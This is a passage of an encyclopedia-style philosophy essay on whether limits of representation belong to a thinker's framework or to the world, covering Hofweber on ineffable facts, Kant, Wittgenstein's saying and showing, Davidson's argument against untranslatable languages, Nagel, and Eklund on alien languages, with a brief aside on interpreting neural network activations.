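# Whether the limits of what a mind or machine can represent lie in its framework or in the world

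## What it means for something to be beyond representation

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Beliefs, sentences, maps and instrument readings are all representations. Many systems that have representations clearly cannot represent everything. Philosophers disagree about whether human thought has this limit too, and about whether such a limit would be a fact about the thinker or about the world.

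A camera with three pixels in a row, each black or white depending on how much light falls on it, can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pictures, few enough to examine them all. Each picture stands for a pattern of light and dark in front of the lens, and it can be wrong, as when a faulty pixel stays black in full sun. None of the eight shows colour. If a red ball fills the view, and then a green ball of the same brightness, the camera forms the same picture both times.

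A system's framework is the set of basic elements from which it builds representations, together with the ways it can combine them. The camera's elements are "light here" and "dark here" for each of three places, and it combines them by setting them side by side. Adding pixels enlarges the set, and twenty pixels would give more than a million pictures, but none would record colour. With red glass over the left pixel, green over the middle one and blue over the right, the two balls give different pictures. There are still only eight possible pictures, but they now record colour instead of where the light falls, so the new framework loses something the old one had. The number of states a system has is therefore not enough to determine what it can represent.

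The camera is only an analogy, because the philosophical question is about thought and language. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2016) points out that a photograph is accurate or inaccurate, whereas the sentence "Grass is green" is true or false. He asks whether there are ineffable facts, meaning facts that human beings cannot, in principle, represent in any thought or sentence. A photograph of something indescribable would not settle whether such facts exist. People who say that words cannot express how happy they are do not settle it either, because "extremely happy" describes them well enough, even if it does not make the listener feel their happiness.

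### In practice and in principle

With enough time and memory, the three-pixel camera could scan a landscape three points at a time and build up a picture as detailed as anyone liked, so its coarseness is a limit in practice. Its inability to record colour is a limit in principle, because no amount of scanning would overcome it.

The same distinction applies to people. Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the distances between all pairs of grains of sand on Earth. He puts the number of grains at about 10²⁴, which makes roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and nobody will live long enough to think or say them all. Yet the distance for any one pair is easy to state, and the whole fact is only a very long string of such statements joined by "and". Lack of contact is a similar kind of limit. Perhaps nobody can think about a particular object unless a chain of causes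 connects them to it. If so, people can't think about objects so remote that no signal from them could have arrived, but only because of where people are. Someone closer, with the same kind of mind, could think about those objects.

A fact can be unknowable or incomprehensible and still be representable. Nobody will ever know whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, because too little evidence survives. But anyone can think that it was odd, or that it was even, and one of those thoughts is true, so the fact is unknowable but not ineffable. Similarly, human beings may be unable to comprehend why anything exists at all, but they can state in one short sentence that something does. However, someone who cannot represent a fact cannot know it or understand why it holds, since both require having a thought about it.

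For an example of what a system cannot represent at all, one has to look at a simpler system from outside, as with the camera and the ball. Nobody can produce a fact that is ineffable for human beings, because producing it would mean stating it. (There may be indirect arguments for such facts all the same, and Hofweber discusses one that starts from honeybees.)

### The incommunicability test

Limits of time, memory and location are easy to set aside as practical matters. Other cases are less clear, and Hofweber accepts that "in principle" can mean several things. He specifies the meaning he intends with what he calls the incommunicability test, which concerns a hypothetical creature that can represent the fact in question and has also mastered a human language. The fact is beyond us in the relevant sense if the creature could not communicate it to us, however hard it tried. Otherwise, we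 only needed help to represent it.

Under this test, remote objects do not give rise to ineffable facts. The creature could tell us its name for the object, and we could then use that name, much as people today refer to Socrates through a long line of earlier speakers. But the same method could make everything communicable. The creature could name the ineffable fact itself "Omega", and we could then say "Omega is true". That sentence would be true exactly when the fact held, but we would have no idea what we had said. Hofweber finds this result "clearly unsatisfactory", so he allows borrowed names for objects but not for facts or propositions. The restriction looks a little ad hoc, but the test needs some such rule to distinguish having a label for something from being able to think it.

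Even if a language can freely add names for objects, it may still lack a way of putting a thought together. A language whose only sentences ascribe a property to an object has no obvious means of saying that one thing happened because another did. Human languages can say this with the word "because". The serious worry is that some facts may require constructions that no human language has.

### Three answers

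If a system cannot represent something, and more time, memory and contact with the thing would not help, the limit may lie in the system's framework. In that case, some other framework would not have the limit. This is plainly true of a black-and-white camera, which cannot record colour.

The limit may instead lie in the world, in one of two ways. There may be nothing further to represent. No system of numerals has a name for a whole number between 3 and 4, because there is no such number. Or there may be something that no framework could capture. Good examples of this are hard to find, but Hofweber considers one candidate. There must be objects about which nobody ever represents anything. Suppose a certain pebble is one of them. Then it is a fact that nobody ever represents anything about this pebble, and it seems that nobody could represent that fact, since doing so would represent something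 about the pebble. Hofweber replies that the thought is an ordinary one, and that the example shows only that it would be false if anyone had it. He allows that a few facts connected with the logical paradoxes might be better candidates.

Framework and world may also not be separable in the way the question assumes. Hofweber concludes that they are not, at least for facts. He distinguishes the world as all the things there are from the world as everything that is the case. Things exist independently of us, so there would have been electrons even if there had been no people. Whether a given claim about electrons is true is generally not up to us either. But on his view, the range of claims that can be true or false does depend on us. He holds that when people speak of "every fact", they are generalising over what their own sentences can say, given names for whatever objects are needed, rather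 than over items that exist apart from language and that language might fail to cover. If so, there can be no facts that human beings are in principle unable to state, and it would be a mistake to attribute this to either an unusually good framework or an unusually simple world.

Hofweber (2023), in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, argues that human minds constrain the totality of facts but do not construct it. The philosopher Donald Davidson had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a theory of meaning, arguing that there could be no language that is in principle untranslatable into ours. Hofweber's case is instead primarily linguistic, as Eklund (2025) observes in *Thomas Hofweber, Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, a review of the book. His argument depends on what speakers are doing when they use phrases like "the fact that" and "everything she said".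 Hofweber describes this as a largely empirical question, which makes his answer unusually vulnerable to evidence about how people use language. If speakers turn out to be referring to independently existing facts, he thinks we should expect some of those facts to be ineffable, and the limit would then lie in our minds.

### A check and its blind spots

One way to decide between these answers is to hold the world fixed, change the framework, and see whether the limit changes. In the camera example, adding the filters while leaving the ball unchanged makes the picture vary with the ball's colour, so the limit was in the camera.

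An arithmetical example, slightly altered from Hofweber's, shows what the check can do and what it misses. Suppose some people have names for the whole numbers, positive and negative, and can add, subtract and multiply but have no notion of division. Those operations on whole numbers always give them whole numbers. If they then learn division, while the numbers themselves stay the same, they can divide 1 by 2 to get a half, and reach 1½, 2½ and so on by addition. The limit has moved, so it belonged to their arithmetic.

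Before they learned to divide, though, nothing would have seemed to be missing. They could state the answer to every question they could ask. For example, 8 − 10 is −2, another whole number. It would seem obvious to them that the whole numbers are all the numbers there are, even though infinitely many fractions lie between any two of them. Some limits are much easier to notice from inside. Hofweber contrasts the arithmeticians with a creature that can represent only things whose English names begin with the letter *b*. It would constantly see things for which it had no concept, and run into scientific questions whose answers it could not state. The arithmeticians never have this experience because their operations always produce numbers they can already name.

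So the check needs someone who has the larger framework or can acquire it. People meet that condition for cameras and for the imagined arithmeticians, but nobody meets it for human thought as a whole. If a limit remains under every framework that people have tried, it may belong to the world, or it may come from something all those frameworks share. The incommunicability test cannot distinguish these possibilities, since a fact that no creature could grasp is also one that no creature could communicate.

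It is also hard to change a person's framework and nothing else, though this is easy with a glass filter. Someone who learns a new vocabulary usually also gets practice with the things it describes. If they can then do something they could not do before, the practice may be the reason, in which case the limit that moved was a limit in practice.

The check also assumes that we can change the framework without changing the world, and Hofweber denies this about facts. He can accept the result for the camera, because balls and light are things, and he agrees that things are independent of us. But no result of the check could count against his view of human thought, because any fact that a new framework revealed would by then be a fact that people can state.

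### Numbers that people can read but not interpret

People know both what state the camera is in and what that state stands for, because somebody built its pixels to respond to light. With an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, they may know only what state it is in. Such a network turns its input into a list of numbers and computes further lists, called activations, on the way to an output. Whoever runs the network can read and change every activation, but no designer assigned them meanings, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes raw lists of numbers as "opaque to a human reader". Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers stand for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designation,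 which means picking out an internal state by its location, its coordinates or a procedure for finding it, from semantic interpretation, which means saying in human concepts what distinction the state encodes. A researcher could know where a state occurs, when it is active and what happens if someone alters it, and still be unable to say what it is about, like the person who can say only that Omega is true. Interpretations are also hard to verify. The AI company Anthropic notes that nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a proposed explanation against it directly. Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it out, which, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), increases the need for monitoring that inspects activations directly. Not everyone accepts that there is a meaning to find. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker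 and Recht, 2026) contends that interpretability treats statistical artefacts as if they were concrete realities, and if that is right, a failure to translate some of these numbers need not mean that human concepts are inadequate.

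## How Kant and Wittgenstein drew a limit from the inside

Nobody can step outside human thought to see where it stops. Immanuel Kant and Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to find a limit from the inside, Kant for knowledge in the 1780s and Wittgenstein for language in a short book he finished in 1918.

### Kant's conditions on experience

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that all knowledge begins with experience but that the mind supplies part of it. Human beings perceive things in space and time, and they make judgements about them with twelve basic concepts, the categories, which include substance and cause. For Kant, these are conditions that anything must meet before a human being can experience it. He argued that people can know in advance that every event they experience will have a cause, because an event without one could never become part of their experience. But this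 explanation covers only appearances, meaning things as they are under these conditions, and Kant held that nobody can know what things are like in themselves.

Someone who knows how the three-pixel camera works can also predict that its next picture will be black and white, but learns nothing from this about the colours in the scene. With a camera, though, they can look at the scene directly.

Since Kant could not do that, how did he know that there was anything on the far side? In *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*, he describes a boundary as something positive that belongs both to what it encloses and to the space around it. Experience cannot set its own boundary, he writes, because each thing we experience only leads to another of the same kind. Reason can reach the boundary, but it finds only a void there, in which it can think "forms of things, but not things themselves".

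The classic objection is that drawing a limit from the inside already involves thinking about both sides of it. G. W. F. Hegel held that nobody can recognise something as a limit without already being, in some sense, beyond it. As James Kreines explains in *Between the Bounds of Experience and Divine Intuition*, Hegel's remedy was to deny that we need even the idea of things in themselves. Without that idea, there is nothing to compare human knowledge with that would make it count as merely limited.

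Kant can reply that people can think that a thing in itself exists while knowing nothing about it, much as they can think that the number of tyrannosaurs was odd without knowing whether it was. This is a reasonable defence of a limit on knowledge, but it would not help anyone who wanted to draw a limit to thought, since they would have to think what they were calling unthinkable. The thought of a thing in itself may also be little more than a label, like "Omega" for a fact that nobody can grasp.

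### Moving the limit into language

In the preface to *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Wittgenstein (1922) starts from the objection that to draw a limit to thinking, we would have to think what cannot be thought. He therefore draws the limit in language, and says that what lies on the other side will be "simply nonsense".

This helps because we can inspect a string of words whether or not it means anything. "Socrates is identical" looks like a sentence, and we can discover that it says nothing without first grasping a thought it fails to express, so there is nothing beyond the limit to think about. But Wittgenstein also holds that a thought is a sentence with a sense, so by drawing a limit to what people can say, he draws one to what they can think.

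To find where the limit falls, Wittgenstein has to explain what sentences do, and he says they are pictures. Suppose someone puts a cup on a table to stand for a church and a book to stand for a station, and lets left stand for west. If the cup is to the left of the book, the model represents the church as west of the station. If the church is actually to the east, the model is wrong, but it still represents something, because a cup and a book can stand in the same spatial relations as two buildings. He calls this shared possibility of arrangement the picture's form of representation.

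The same person could not make the model represent that shared form. Moving the cup would only change the claim about where the church is, and adding a spoon for the town hall would only add more claims of the same sort. No arrangement represents the fact that cups can be arranged as buildings can, although every arrangement is an instance of it. Wittgenstein wrote that a picture "cannot represent its form of representation; it shows it forth".

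English can describe the cup and the book, so this limit so far applies only to tabletop models. Wittgenstein makes the larger claim that every picture, whatever it consists of, has something in common with reality. A written score, a gramophone record and the sound waves of a symphony look nothing alike, but they share a structure, and a musician can recover the symphony from the score. Wittgenstein uses "logical form" to mean the least that any picture must share with what it depicts. A sentence that described logical form from outside would have to lack it, and so would not be a sentence. To give such a description, we would have to place ourselves outside logic, "that is outside the world".

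A second reason, which the Wittgenstein scholar P. M. S. Hacker stresses in *Was He Trying to Whistle It?*, is that a sentence with a sense must leave reality two alternatives, yes or no. "The church is west of the station" does so. But the claim that light blue is lighter than dark blue leaves no alternative, since the two colours could not be related in any other way, and so on Wittgenstein's view it says nothing. Hacker points out that the ordinary sentences "The Cambridge flag is light blue" and "The Oxford flag is dark blue" nevertheless show that light blue is lighter than dark blue.

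Wittgenstein also gives simpler cases. Two sentences containing the same name show that they are about the same object. "It is raining or it is not raining" gives no information about the weather, but the fact that it is true in any weather shows something about the logic of "or" and "not". He concludes that what can be shown cannot be said.

### Why "There are objects" fails

Wittgenstein adapted a logical notation from Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell in which the ordinary sentence "There are books" becomes "for some x, x is a book". The variable x holds a place for the name of any object, and the words "is a book" are true of some objects and false of others.

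If "There are objects" worked in the same way, it would become "for some x, x is an object". But whatever x might stand for is already an object, so "is an object" cannot be false of anything. Wittgenstein says that when people use the word "object" properly, a variable can replace it. "There are two objects that are red" becomes "for some x and some y, x is red and y is red", where different letters stand for different objects. If we remove "is red", we are left with two variables and say nothing about them. He calls notions like "object" formal concepts, and he counts "fact", "function" and "number" among them.

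Wittgenstein anticipated the objection that "for some x, x is identical with x" expresses that there are things, since it is true if anything exists. If "There are no things" meant that nothing is identical with itself, he asks, wouldn't it also be true if there were things that were not identical with themselves? More radically, he drops the identity sign. He holds that identity is not a relation between objects, and he uses one sign for each object instead. The proposed sentence then cannot be written. If there were infinitely many objects, a language would reflect this by having infinitely many names with different meanings, but no sentence in it would state that there were infinitely many objects.

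Standard logic today keeps the identity sign, which makes it easy to write "there are at least two objects". Anyone who finds that sentence intelligible has a reason to reject the example, or at least to ask for a better argument against identity. The general claim about logical form does not depend on this example, but it is harder to believe without good ones.

### Language, world or both

Wittgenstein describes logical form as the form of reality and says that logic "fills the world". So when he writes that "the limits of my language mean the limits of my world", he need not mean that language restricts the world. If language and the world share a single form, neither has imposed it on the other. Kant, by contrast, traced the form of experience to the human mind. Wittgenstein would have to say that the limit belongs to both language and the world, or that asking which one it belongs to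 assumes a gap between them that does not exist.

Wittgenstein did not think that every framework is bound up with the world in this way. He compares Newtonian mechanics to a net laid over a white surface with irregular black spots. We describe the surface by calling each square of the net black or white, and with a fine enough net the description can be as accurate as we like. A net of triangles would also work, and might be simpler to use. Since some net can describe any surface, we learn nothing about this one by finding that a net can describe it, but we do learn something from how fine the net must be. We can tell what the framework contributes by trying another net. We cannot change logic in this way, because whatever the shape of the mesh, we still have to say of each patch that it is black or that it is not.

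In *On Saying and Showing*, the philosopher A. W. Moore also illustrates the contrast with a very limited language in which every sentence gives the grid coordinates of something on the Earth's surface. Its speakers can't use it to say where the grid itself lies, though they need to know where some point on the grid is to understand the sentences. A richer language can supply this information, so the limit belongs to the first language. The claim in the *Tractatus* is much stronger, because it covers every possible language.

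It is tempting to add "every possible language that we could understand". Wittgenstein himself writes of "the language which I understand", and some creature with a quite different way of taking in the world might be able to state what human beings are only shown. Moore's response is that the qualification means something only if we can recognise an alternative, and we cannot. He accepts that reflection still inclines us to believe in one. He treats this as a further thing that we are shown, and holds that any attempt to state it produces a falsehood. The position is consistent, but it gives a doubter little reason to give up the doubt. (Hofweber's idealism about facts raises a similar worry.)

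### Russell's second language

In his introduction to the *Tractatus*, Russell observed that Wittgenstein "manages to say a good deal about what cannot be said". As a way out, he suggested that perhaps every language has a structure that nobody can describe in that language, but that a second language can describe. Describing the second language's structure would take a third, and the hierarchy may have no end. In effect, he proposed that all languages are like the map grid.

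Logicians now routinely describe one formal language in another, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski's shows that they must do so to define truth for a rich enough language. Wittgenstein would reply, as Russell foresaw, that his account applies to the whole hierarchy of languages. In his view, the second language must also share logical form with reality for its sentences to be about anything, so what all the languages have in common remains unsaid at every level. Russell thought the only retort was to deny that there is a totality of such languages.

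The disagreement is about whether all languages share one form. If each has its own, then every particular limit can be overcome in some richer framework, and language as such has no limit. But no language in Russell's hierarchy can describe a form that all languages share. Describing a language's grammar is also a more modest task than stating what its sentences share with the world, and the first may be possible without the second.

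### What cannot be whistled

In the second-to-last remark of the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein accepts that his own sentences, which are full of words such as "object", "fact" and "proposition", are nonsense. He says that anyone who understands him will eventually recognise this, and must then discard the sentences like a ladder they have climbed.

Frank Ramsey, the young Cambridge mathematician who translated the *Tractatus*, objected that if philosophy is nonsense, we must take this seriously and not pretend that it is "important nonsense". He also remarked that what we can't say we can't say, "and we can't whistle it either". Diamond (2010) calls it an unchecked legend that this second remark was a reply to Wittgenstein's whole treatment of the unsayable, but Ramsey's objection doesn't depend on it. If people can think only what they can say, it is hard to see how they could grasp an unsayable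 truth. The same difficulty applies to Wittgenstein's argument for the limit, because he ends by calling the sentences that state it nonsense.

Hacker still takes the book to be committed to ineffable truths. He reads its nonsensical sentences as failed attempts to say what well-formed sentences, like the two about the flags, show. On his reading, the nonsensical sentences show nothing themselves. Kuusela (2023) objects that Wittgenstein never acknowledged such a notion of truth, and adds that if nonsense can convey truths about what other sentences show, the distinction between saying and showing may collapse.

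Conant and Diamond (2004), in *On Reading the Tractatus Resolutely*, defend an alternative, now known as the resolute reading. Resolute readers deny that the sentences in question convey ineffable insights, or that recognising them as nonsense requires a theory of meaning laid down in the book. Conant and Diamond present their opponents with a dilemma. If "nonsense" is meant in some weaker sense, then people can think a great deal that they cannot say, contrary to what the book was supposed to establish. If it is meant literally, the theory that was supposed to explain the limit is unintelligible.

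Danièle Moyal-Sharrock accepts a version of the first option in *The Good Sense of Nonsense*. She argues that Wittgenstein used "nonsense" mainly as a technical description and never disowned his sentences. She must then also distinguish saying something from merely speaking, in order to explain how the *Tractatus* communicates anything.

On the resolute view, "There are objects" is nonsense, just as "There are frabbles" is, because nobody has given "object" a meaning as a describing word, though somebody could. Conant and Diamond warn against picturing the limits of thought as the border of a territory, with more land on the other side. If they are right, there is nothing beyond the limit that language fails to express.

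Hacker replies that Diamond's argument depends on the passages about formal concepts, which use those same concepts and so ought to be nonsense too. He also cites the preface, where Wittgenstein calls the truth of the thoughts communicated in the book "unassailable and definitive", and a 1919 letter in which Wittgenstein told Russell that the book's main contention was the theory of what can be said and what can only be shown. Conant and Diamond answer the first objection by saying that they apply no theory. They understand clarification as an activity in which readers come to see for themselves that they meant nothing by certain words. That may be so, but it does not explain what Wittgenstein told Russell. Hacker's account of what Wittgenstein believed in 1918 looks more likely, though he largely agrees with his opponents that the book's position cannot be upheld.

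### Knowledge without a truth

Moore proposes that some things are ineffable but that no truths are. In *Ineffability and Religion* he argues first that a truth must be expressible somehow, because to speak of *a* truth is to allow that something, such as a belief or a claim, could be true. He then argues that it must be possible to combine any two true representations into a third. One might belong to a cockroach finding its way back to some scrambled eggs, and the other might be an abstruse belief about human endurance. Nothing could combine them from the cockroach's point of view, and Moore thinks only language is abstract enough to do it. He concludes that every truth can be put into words. A believer in ineffable facts would probably resist the second step, since it assumes that everything true can be brought together in a single representation.

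According to Moore, knowledge is different because not all of it is knowledge that something is so. His example is knowing what it is for something to be green, which enables someone to find out that a leaf is green. If the leaf were brown, a belief that it was green would be mistaken, but the person would still know what it is for something to be green. That knowledge is not correct or incorrect about anything, so it has no content to put into words. Some philosophers would reject the example because they hold that knowing how to do something always consists in knowing a fact.

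Moore applied this idea to the *Tractatus* in Moore and Sullivan (2003), *Ineffability and Nonsense*. He suggests that the book's nonsense conveys ineffable understanding but no ineffable truth, which he thinks does considerable justice to both readings. "There are objects" would then be a failed attempt to put into words what people understand when they can use names and variables. This partly answers Ramsey, because being able to use a name is not a truth that anyone needs to convey without stating it.

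Moore's denial of ineffable truths is weaker than it sounds. He counts a truth as expressible if some finite being could in principle understand a sentence, in some possible language, that entails it. A truth that only Martians could state would count as expressible, even if no human could ever understand their sentence.

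## Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of the idea of a language that in principle cannot be translated into ours.

Davidson attacked the idea that people from different cultures or periods may have different conceptual schemes. A conceptual scheme is a framework of categories that people supposedly impose on their experience. If schemes can differ completely, one person's beliefs may have no counterparts among another's, and what counts as real may depend on the scheme. Davidson noticed that people who describe exotic schemes always manage to do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions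 "live in different worlds", but he described the older worlds very well in modern terms.

These examples prove little by themselves, since Whorf could have been wrong about Hopi and still right that some languages cannot be translated. Davidson therefore considers the extreme case, a language with no significant part that we could translate.

### The argument in steps

1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, nobody can translate their languages into each other. Davidson identifies a scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another.
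2. To count something as a language when we cannot translate it, we need some other test. The usual proposal is that every language stands in a certain relation to the world, or to experience, and philosophers describe this relation as either organising or fitting.
3. A language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. If we can tell that another language sorts the same things as ours, we can translate a good deal of it.
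4. A set of sentences fits the world, or fits all possible experience, just in case the sentences are true.
5. So a completely different scheme would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.
6. We do not understand what it is for sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
7. So we have no intelligible idea of a completely different scheme.

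In support of step 3, Davidson points out that someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. If we told them to organise the closet itself and leave the clothes alone, they would not know what to do. Likewise, to organise experience we would have to pick out particular experiences, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, and we pick these out in familiar ways. Another language may have words that match none of ours, but we can point this out only because we share enough concepts with its speakers to identify what those words apply to.

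Step 4 is more contentious. A theory can fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false, but Davidson means all possible evidence, past, present and future. He thinks that fitting all of that evidence is the same thing as being true. A realist might object that two theories could agree about every possible observation but disagree about what lies behind them. However, this would not supply the missing test for a language, because we would still have to know which observations an alien sentence predicted, and it is hard to see how we could know that without interpreting it.

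The argument depends most on step 6, for which Davidson relies on Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence of that language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true in German if and only if snow is white." The last three words translate the German sentence into the language of the theory. When the theory is about English, the sentence itself reappears, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Davidson thinks this requirement captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. If so, we cannot separate truth from translation, and we could not write any of these statements for an untranslatable language.

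But a speaker of that language could presumably write the whole theory in it. Our failure to write one in English seems to be a fact about English, and does not obviously show that the other language contains no truths. People also seem to apply the idea of truth before they can translate anything. An archaeologist who finds tablets in an undeciphered script may suppose that some of them are accurate records of sheep. Davidson could reply that she is supposing that someone could translate them. That would describe her fairly, but it does not show that nobody could suppose a text to be true without supposing that it can be translated.

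Davidson also considers whether we could reach an untranslatable language in stages. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

This reply rests on a close connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents himself as believing it, and we could hardly attribute so specific a belief to anyone whose words we could not translate. Davidson suspects that any evidence that we could never interpret an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. He says this should be the conclusion of an argument rather than true by definition.

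Davidson concludes that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. Strictly, this concerns what we could find out, so there might still be radically different concepts that we could never recognise. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that we cannot form the concept of an alien scheme but allows that many such schemes may exist, which would put the limit in our own thought.

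Davidson would not accept this description of his result. In his view, if we cannot make sense of saying that schemes differ, we cannot make sense of saying that everyone shares one either. He rejects the picture of a scheme on one side and an uninterpreted world on the other. Without it, people would be in direct touch with familiar objects, and what they say about them would still be objectively true or false. On this view, asking whether a limit on thought belongs to our framework or to the world is a mistake, because the question relies on that picture.

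### When only part of a language resists

Failures of translation are usually local, and Davidson treats them separately. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

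You can interpret a speaker only by working out his beliefs and his meanings together. With a complete stranger, you would have to start from which sentences he accepts as true and in what circumstances. You would also have to assume that he is right about most things, as you see them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson thinks interpretation requires it, because no particular disagreement would make sense without a large background of agreement.

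When a foreign sentence is hard to translate, we can say either that its speakers have a different concept or that they hold a different belief. Davidson argues that no general principle or evidence could force us to choose one explanation over the other, and concludes that partial failures of translation do not give the idea of a conceptual scheme a solid meaning either.

This last step looks too quick. Some cases may clearly fall on one side even if there may be no sharp line between differences in concepts and differences in beliefs. The people who had whole numbers but no notion of division did not hold a different opinion about halves, since they had no way of saying anything about them. People with fractions can translate everything these arithmeticians say, but the arithmeticians cannot translate statements about fractions. Davidson mentions in a parenthesis that he will neglect possible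 asymmetries between languages. Someone who worries that human thought is limited is worried about this kind of asymmetry, with humans on the poorer side.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel's reply to Davidson, in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, depends on an asymmetry of this sort. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) gives a detailed account of the reply. Nagel took Davidson to be a kind of idealist, committed to the claim that we could conceive of whatever exists. Nagel compares us with people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never grasp some truths that we can, because they lack the necessary concepts and could not be taught them. He then imagines beings whose minds surpass ours as much as ours surpass theirs. It seems that these beings could conceive of things that we cannot.

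A philosopher among the nine-year-olds could use Davidson's reasoning. She understands truth only through translation into the language that she and her friends speak, so she would conclude that every truth can be expressed in that language. She would be wrong, because we could state a truth that it can't express. That gives us some reason to distrust the argument when we apply it to ourselves.

The analogy is imperfect because the nine-year-olds can understand much of what we say, such as remarks about rain and dinner, while Davidson's main argument is about languages that cannot be translated at all. But step 6 does not depend on how much of a language is untranslatable. If truth makes no sense apart from translation, a single untranslatable truth is as unintelligible as a language full of them. If Davidson meant to rule out even one such truth, as Nagel assumed, the nine-year-olds are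 a counterexample. If he meant to rule out only wholly untranslatable languages, there may be many truths we cannot understand, as long as we can translate some of what is said by the beings who can state them.

The nine-year-olds can't identify a single truth they are missing, as Davidson could point out, but they might still have good evidence that they are missing some. They could see that the adults agree with one another after exchanging strange symbols and can then predict the next eclipse to the minute. Since they already understand much of what the adults say, they could reasonably think that the symbols are language too.

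Edward objects that Nagel explains only why it is intuitive to believe in truths beyond our grasp, and never discusses the appeal to Tarski. He compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. The objection seems fair to what Nagel wrote, but the philosopher among the nine-year-olds could also appeal to Tarski and would still be wrong. Nagel's example is therefore a reason to think that something in Davidson's argument fails, though it does not show what.

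Edward prefers a different example. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign because the other could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players try to explain this and show it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests suggest that the child will only ever understand much simpler cases. Yet the child knows every word of the explanation, so the child's language can express a truth that the child cannot grasp. Edward uses the example to defend Davidson from the charge of idealism, arguing that even if our language can express every truth, it does not follow that we could understand every truth.

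The child may need only more time and memory, however, since each move on its own is easy to follow. That would make the limit a practical one, like the one that stops people from listing the distances between grains of sand. The nine-year-olds are different because they lack concepts. The defence also fits awkwardly with Davidson's remark that we should not think of languages as "separable from souls", since it requires our language to contain sentences that none of us could ever understand.

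### Eklund's explorer

The examples so far have mostly concerned missing words and concepts. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund considers languages whose sentences are built from different kinds of parts than ours. Eklund imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet much like Earth. Its inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but none of the words in their language belongs to any of our linguistic categories. The explorer learned their language by living among them, and taught some of them ours. They learned when to utter our sentences, but could not believe that the sentences could be true or that the world contained such things as objects, properties and relations.

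If we believe the explorer, we might conclude that at most one of the two languages can express truths, or that the languages are merely different notations for the same features of the world. Eklund also considers the possibility that the world is rich enough to contain both our objects and properties and whatever the other language's sentences are about. He calls a language alien if it differs in structure from familiar languages at the level of meaning. Alien structure, if there is any, is structure in the world that only an alien language could present.

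Many strange languages are not alien in this sense. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, people speak a language without nouns. Instead of "The moon rose above the river", they say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund observes in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* that this language still relies on verbs, which we have too. A language could also have a single word for things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Eklund argues in *AI and Alien Languages* that such words may be too odd for us to learn in practice, but would still be ordinary predicates, meaning expressions that describe things.

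Unfamiliar grammar is not enough to make a language alien either. Suppose every sentence in a language is a string of expressions of one type, such as "αβγ". In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's 2024 book of the same name, Mahant (2025) explains that we may be able to paraphrase this as "α, β and γ stand in relation R to each other". The language would then differ from a familiar one only in form. Eklund does not accept that this sort of argument rules out alien languages in general, but he agrees that differences in grammar do not make a language alien.

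Eklund suggests constructing an example that is at least "somewhat alien" by taking a false theory of our own language and supposing that it is true of another. For example, Gottlob Frege held that predicates refer to special entities that no name or similar expression can refer to. Most philosophers reject this, partly because the phrase "the referent of 'horse'" seems to refer to such an entity. But perhaps the predicates of some other language do work as Frege thought. Eklund admits that the same objection applies there, since we could use a similar phrase to refer to what one of those predicates refers to. But he thinks it may be easier to accept that we cannot explain how an alien language works than that we cannot explain our own.

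He also makes up entities called flurgs and a kind of expression called a flebeleb. In English, on one common view, only names and similar expressions refer to objects, while both names and predicates refer to properties. Names and flebelebs could both refer to flurgs, but no flebeleb could refer to a property. English speakers could name a flurg, but they would have no flebelebs.

None of this shows that there could be an alien language, and Eklund allows that critics may be able to explain away every example. He believes such a language is possible because he sees no reason against it. In particular, he denies that Davidson's argument shows that every sentence must contain a predicate. He seems to be right, since none of its seven steps mentions predicates.

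Davidson could still ask how we know that the explorer has learned a language at all, but this objection is less damaging here than it was for the Saturnian. The explorer speaks English as we do, so we need not wonder whether we have misunderstood her, and if we doubt her report, we can go and live on the planet ourselves. If her story is coherent, people can learn a language that they cannot translate into their own, and what that language expresses would not be beyond us by the incommunicability test. It is harder to tell whether the story is coherent, because people can often follow a story without noticing that it describes something impossible.

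### Describing and presenting

Talking about alien structure in English may seem to show that English can represent it. Eklund replies that English can describe alien structure but cannot present it. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) explains this distinction and then argues that it does not answer the objection.

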